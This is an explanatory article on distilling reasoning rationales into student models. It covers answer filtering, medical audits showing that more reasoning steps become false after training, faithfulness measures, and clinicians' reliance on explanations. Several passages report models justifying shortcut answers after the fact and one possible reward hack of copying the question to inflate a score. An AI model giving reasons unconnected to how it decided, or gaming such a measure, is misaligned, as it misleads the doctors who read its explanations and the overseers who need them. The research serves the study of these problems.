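Even if students can learn from incorrect rationales, a developer who has reference answers might still do better by removing them. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested this on a collection of 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 rationales, mostly about mathematics and code. Their filter had relied on matching answers and running tests. They trained two students on the verified collection and two on an unverified version of it:

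| Student | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5% | 62.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9% | 45.0% |

So verification seems to have helped the large student and hurt the small one. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.6 points, much smaller than either difference. But they presumably reflect repeated testing of the same trained models, and a second training run might give different results. The large student's gain is still the best evidence that filtering helps. It was 2.0 to 3.2 points in each of mathematics, code and science.

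A filter also changes the number and difficulty of the examples. Suppose a teacher attempts 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones once each, and answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. The filter keeps 450 easy examples and 150 hard ones, so the training set shrinks by 40% and the share of hard questions falls from 50% to 25%.

That could cancel out the benefit of removing errors, because hard questions seem to be valuable. In other experiments, Guha and colleagues found that picking questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses from a model, raised average scores by 4% to 6% over picking at random.

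They also compared filters on training sets of equal size. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of them. The student averaged 41.6% when they chose the answers at random and 40.0% when a GPT model first removed those it judged incorrect. The drop therefore wasn't due to having fewer examples, although the filter may still have favoured easy questions. No filter they tried in any subject helped enough to keep, so they did not filter the answers in their final data set of 1.2 million examples.

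Filters that make mistakes do worse. For programming questions, the team kept only the Python solutions that passed tests written by GPT-4o-mini. A student model trained on this set scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for one trained on an unfiltered set of the same size. When the team removed proof questions, which its program couldn't check properly, the student's average fell from 41.9% to 39.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of 1.3 points.

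The strictness of the check may matter even more. A rule-based program approved 83,000 of the 114,000 rationales, while a model judge approved all of them. Student models trained on the smaller set scored 22.7% on the 2025 AIME, and those trained on the full set scored 44.0%. Losing about a quarter of the examples seems unlikely to explain such a gap by itself. The program may have rejected correct answers to hard problems because their form was unusual, but chance could also play a part, since the AIME has only 30 problems.

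### A gain of two answers

For subjects outside mathematics and code, the most relevant test of filtering comes from Yuan and colleagues. They removed the science examples in which Llama 3.3 70B's response disagreed with the reference answer, according to a model judge, which left 7,646 of 12,349. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the full set and on the filtered one:

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
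|---|---|---|
| None | 31.82% | 49.79% |
| Unfiltered | 31.82% | 49.92% |
| Filtered | 32.15% | 50.06% |

Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that the reference answers are useful, but the differences on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are both well within the noise. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and each score averages three versions of the model saved during training. Of the resulting 594 answers, the model trained on filtered data got 191 right and the other model got 189 right. For a score near 32% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.3 points, ten times the size of the gain.

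Neither set improved the student much, so the experiment could hardly show which was better. At most, it suggests that a developer can discard 38% of such examples to save on training without losing accuracy.

### When the task is to know things

The evidence comes mainly from small students. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* fine-tuned no model larger than 14 billion parameters and acknowledges that much larger ones might behave differently. There are a few hints that correctness matters more for larger students. Verification helped only the larger OpenThoughts student, and true rationales outperformed false ones on CoTemp only with the 8-billion-parameter student. A strong student may already have the reasoning patterns that a weak one learns from any competent example, which would leave it with more to gain from correct content. But completely flawed solutions also badly hurt the performance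 of a 2-billion-parameter student, so size can't fully explain when correctness matters.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns questions that require the student to recall facts, such as a medical question whose answer depends on remembering the right dose. In most of the mathematics experiments, the student probably knew the necessary facts already and had to learn how to use them. In Bhambri and colleagues' experiments, the facts were in the passage.

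False facts could also affect a model more than slips do, because supervised fine-tuning pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. Slips tend to produce many different wrong values, so the right value can still be the most frequent. A false fact may instead produce the same wrong value repeatedly, much as majority voting fails when a model keeps repeating one mistake.

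But if a teacher has learned the wrong rule of employment law, that rule will appear in nearly all of its rationales on the subject. A few such examples may not change a student that has already learned the correct rule, but a student that hasn't learned it has no other source for it. The closest case researchers have tested is invented formulas in mathematics, which did serious harm.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, student models trained on incorrect science rationales scored as well on general science tests as those trained on correct ones. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the tests may not cover the facts that the rationales got wrong. To find out whether the students learned those errors, researchers would have to test them on the same facts, as Yu and colleagues did with their mathematics problems.

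Correct answers might hide errors in a model's reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that a student model in the medical domain made more reasoning errors after training than before, even on questions it answered correctly both times.

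## What is lost besides accuracy when rationales are not checked?

A student model can give better answers while its written reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* measured this in medicine, where a doctor may read the rationale as well as the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's rationales for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy by majority vote rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of reasoning steps that a model judge marked false also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%.

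### The medical audit

DeepSeek wrote two rationales with correct answers for each of 10,178 training questions. After five wrong answers in a row, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. This produced 870 of the 20,356 rationales, or 4.3%.

They then audited one rationale from each model for each of 1,273 test questions:

1. A program cuts the rationale into steps, starting a new one at each numbered line. If there are no numbers, each paragraph is a step.
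2. The judge, Kimi-K2.6, reads the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step. It doesn't see the rest of the rationale, so a persuasive overall argument can't sway it.
3. The judge labels the step correct, false or uncertain. Its instructions are to ignore tone and how confident the step sounds.
4. The error rate is the number of false steps divided by the number of correct and false steps together.

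A step is false if any claim in it is false. In one example, both models chose the right option, but when discussing a wrong option, the trained model confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The untrained model discussed that option correctly.

The trained model also wrote shorter rationales, which affects the error rate. The judge counted 3,117 false steps before training and 4,113 after, an increase of about a third, while the number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058. If the number of correct steps had stayed the same, the error rate would have risen only to 37%.

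The rates also depend on the judge. Two clinicians independently labelled 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written them:

| Judge | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| First clinician | 4.4% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Second clinician | 8.3% | 23.7% | 36.6% |

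Both clinicians found an increase of about 13 points, so Kimi probably overestimates the size of the effect but gets the direction right. The clinicians gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps. Most of the errors they found were medically false or clinically critical claims. GLM-4-32B's low figures are less informative because it abstained on most of the steps.

An answer filter would not remove the problem. On the 784 questions that both models answered correctly, 22.1% of the steps were false before training and 37.5% after. Among all the trained model's rationales with correct answers, 40.5% of steps were false, which is still higher than the untrained model's rate with no filter. Filters miss false steps in mathematics too, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that they miss more as problems get longer. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Gazal-R1* as a drawback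 of training their medical model on multiple-choice questions.

The vote counts help explain how accuracy could rise at the same time. Training changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the untrained model's second most common choice. Moving some votes from one option to another presumably takes less medical knowledge than explaining why three options are wrong.

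### What made the rationales worse

The answer-shown rationales made up 4.3% of the training set but seem to account for about a quarter of the increase in false steps. The researchers trained another student without them and audited it on 500 questions. False steps per question rose by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 16.0 for the original student. The one-quarter estimate is rough because each student was trained only once.

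Most of the increase must have another cause. A student trained on rationales from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, had a lower error rate (41.1%), even though 11.0% of its training rationales were answer-shown.

The effect was smaller in larger students, and one weak student appeared to improve. These figures come from a single attempt at each of 500 questions:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False steps before | False steps after |
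|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |

The researchers think a capable student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right, whereas Mistral 7B was weak enough to gain basic competence from the same data. That is plausible, but Mistral's improvement is doubtful because the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of its steps after training, up from 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were false, Mistral's error rate would have stayed at about 57%.

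The change in error rate also varied by subject. The rate stayed at about 9% on school science questions, which have short rationales closely tied to the answer. In school mathematics it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but there the teacher's rationales contained more errors than the untrained student's.

Other evidence from medicine is weaker. *ASCENT* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on an existing set of medical rationales and found that the clinical validity of their reasoning dropped markedly from the third diagnostic step onwards. Only one clinician rated the rationales, and the sample was small.

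Accuracy and sound reasoning can also improve together. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians compared responses from Qwen3-8B before and after training on 521 questions, without knowing which was which. They rated the trained model's rationales higher overall, and higher on average even for questions that both versions got wrong. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) used a less laborious check, discarding rationales that often led the model to wrong answers on follow-up questions. The trained models then wrote more correct rationales.

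### Does the answer depend on the rationale?

Even a true rationale may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu and colleagues tracked this with two measures on their 40 puzzle-like tasks.

*Causal importance* measures how much the model's answer depends on the rationale. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its original answer if it has to answer after k of the rationale's T tokens. The measure is the average difference between pₖ and p_T, the probability after the full rationale:

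CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that assigns its answer a 90% probability before it starts reasoning, and keeps it at 90% throughout, scores zero.

*Sufficiency* measures whether someone else could get the answer from the rationale alone. A program first deletes the answer from the rationale. The rationale then scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer from it with and without the question, and 0 otherwise.

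Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. The train rationale with two cancelling errors could do well on both, because its steps lead to 17:15 whether or not the reader has seen the question. In the medical audit, too, the trained Qwen3-8B settled on its answer later than the untrained model, but more of its steps were false. Before writing any reasoning, it gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the untrained model.

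Training with verifiable rewards lowered each measure on almost half of the tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately was about 5 points more accurate on average than one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first was about 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from its instructions.

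The decline isn't universal. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and both measures rose with it.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on written explanations before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write clear explanations, as if for a student, and left out the final answers so that the model would learn only the reasoning. Without this fine-tuning, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 explanations per task, importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations.

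The other remedy needs no expert rationales. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × (causal importance or sufficiency)

Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its rationale. The researchers therefore also computed a stricter score after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and that score improved too.

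Both measures use the model's own answer instead of a reference answer, so a developer could apply them to some tasks that have no answer key, if the answers are short enough to compare. In these experiments, though, the main reward still came from an automatic check.

### Readers who rely on the explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

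But when GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, the radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time if it was right. The wrong explanations evidently didn't deter them, and this did no harm to their diagnoses, the only thing the study measured. But a doctor who believes a false explanation may apply it to the next patient, and an answer filter lets through this same combination of a correct answer and faulty reasoning.

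People also miss errors when asked to look for them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a scene, along with an explanation. Most of the explanations contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 66% of explanations with invented details, 39% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of the sound ones. Trust in the model correlated with agreement with its verdict (0.82), so a reader who likes the conclusion may not examine the reasons closely.

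Apparent evidence can even lead a doctor to abandon a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians a tool that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the tool was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the tool in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small and concern citations rather than rationales. Physicians who were already unsure may also have been more likely to see support.

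Readers can tell little about a rationale's overall reliability from its wording. The medical student model used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after training as before, although many more of its steps were false. Readers could still use cautious wording to find weak points within a single rationale, because cautious steps were more likely to be false than confident ones.

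### Overseers who want to understand the model

An overseer reads rationales to find out why a model gave an answer, perhaps to catch a shortcut or a bad motive before it causes trouble. This works only if the steps are the ones the model actually relied on.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). The researchers suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But several symptoms often point to the same disease, and removing one shouldn't change a well-supported diagnosis, so the test probably makes the explanations look less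 faithful than they are. An uncertain model is also more likely to change its answer no matter which concept is deleted, which may help explain the higher rate for wrong answers.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a rationale affected later ones. They removed single sentences from rationales for school mathematics problems and recorded which later sentences changed. Then they asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed a given later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

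The experiment shows that people can't predict how removing a sentence affects what the model writes next, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand the mathematics. In the paper's example, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing a sentence like that can change how the model phrases its next thought without changing the argument.

The results from Yu and colleagues are a better reason for caution because they concern the final answer. If cutting a rationale short leaves the answer unchanged, an overseer who reads the rationale learns little about how the model decided. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which an outside overseer may not have.

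### Developers who train the next model

If a developer trained the next model on the medical student model's rationales that reached correct answers, about 40% of the steps in those rationales would be false by Kimi's count, compared with 17% in the original teacher's test rationales.

There seems to be no direct evidence that errors accumulate from one generation of models to the next, though it is natural to expect that they do. No published study appears to have counted false steps in rationales over several generations.

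The closest research concerns ordinary text. *Break Step* (2026) summarises the theory that errors build up gradually when each model trains on the previous one's output, but stay within bounds if real data remain in the training set. In earlier experiments, repeated phrases appeared within ten generations. Rationales could behave differently because an answer filter discards some of the bad output in each round. The filter would keep the answers from drifting but constrain the steps much less. In medicine, the equivalent of real data would be rationales written by doctors, which are scarce and expensive.

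One generation is also a poor basis for predicting the next. The medical student model made far more errors than its teacher, and a second student might repeat that jump or be no worse than the first. Lee and colleagues showed that rationales one model wrote after being shown the answers can make students from other model families less accurate, but they too followed only one step from teacher to student.

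Accuracy scores might not reveal a decline in the quality of rationales. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu and colleagues found that student models learned mathematics almost as well from incorrect rationales as from correct ones. Successive models could therefore keep scoring well while their explanations got worse, and nobody would notice without auditing the steps.

### Must a rationale be true?

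Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect rationales to be true. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that there is little evidence for calling them "reasoning" or "thinking", and that doing so creates false confidence. Valmeekam, who found that models can learn formal problems from irrelevant rationales, suggests that a rationale may work like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely even if people can't make sense of it. On this view, it matters little whether each step is true.

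A mistake in a rationale hardly matters when people use only the answer and can check it some other way. For example, if a program passes thorough tests, a developer could hide the model's rationale and lose nothing.

But the argument does not support showing people unchecked rationales as explanations. Valmeekam considers it unwise to rely on them for safety monitoring in critical domains. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes the middle position that the text is an important part of how the model reaches its answer but not a faithful account of the computation. A false claim about the kidneys can still mislead a doctor, whether or not it influenced the model's answer.

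For tasks without an automatic check, a person may have only the model's reasons to judge the answer by. Suppose someone asks how to respond to a hurtful letter from their brother, and the model advises waiting a month because he has always reacted badly to quick replies. If the model invented that history, the advice might still be good, but the person has lost the best way to tell whether it is.
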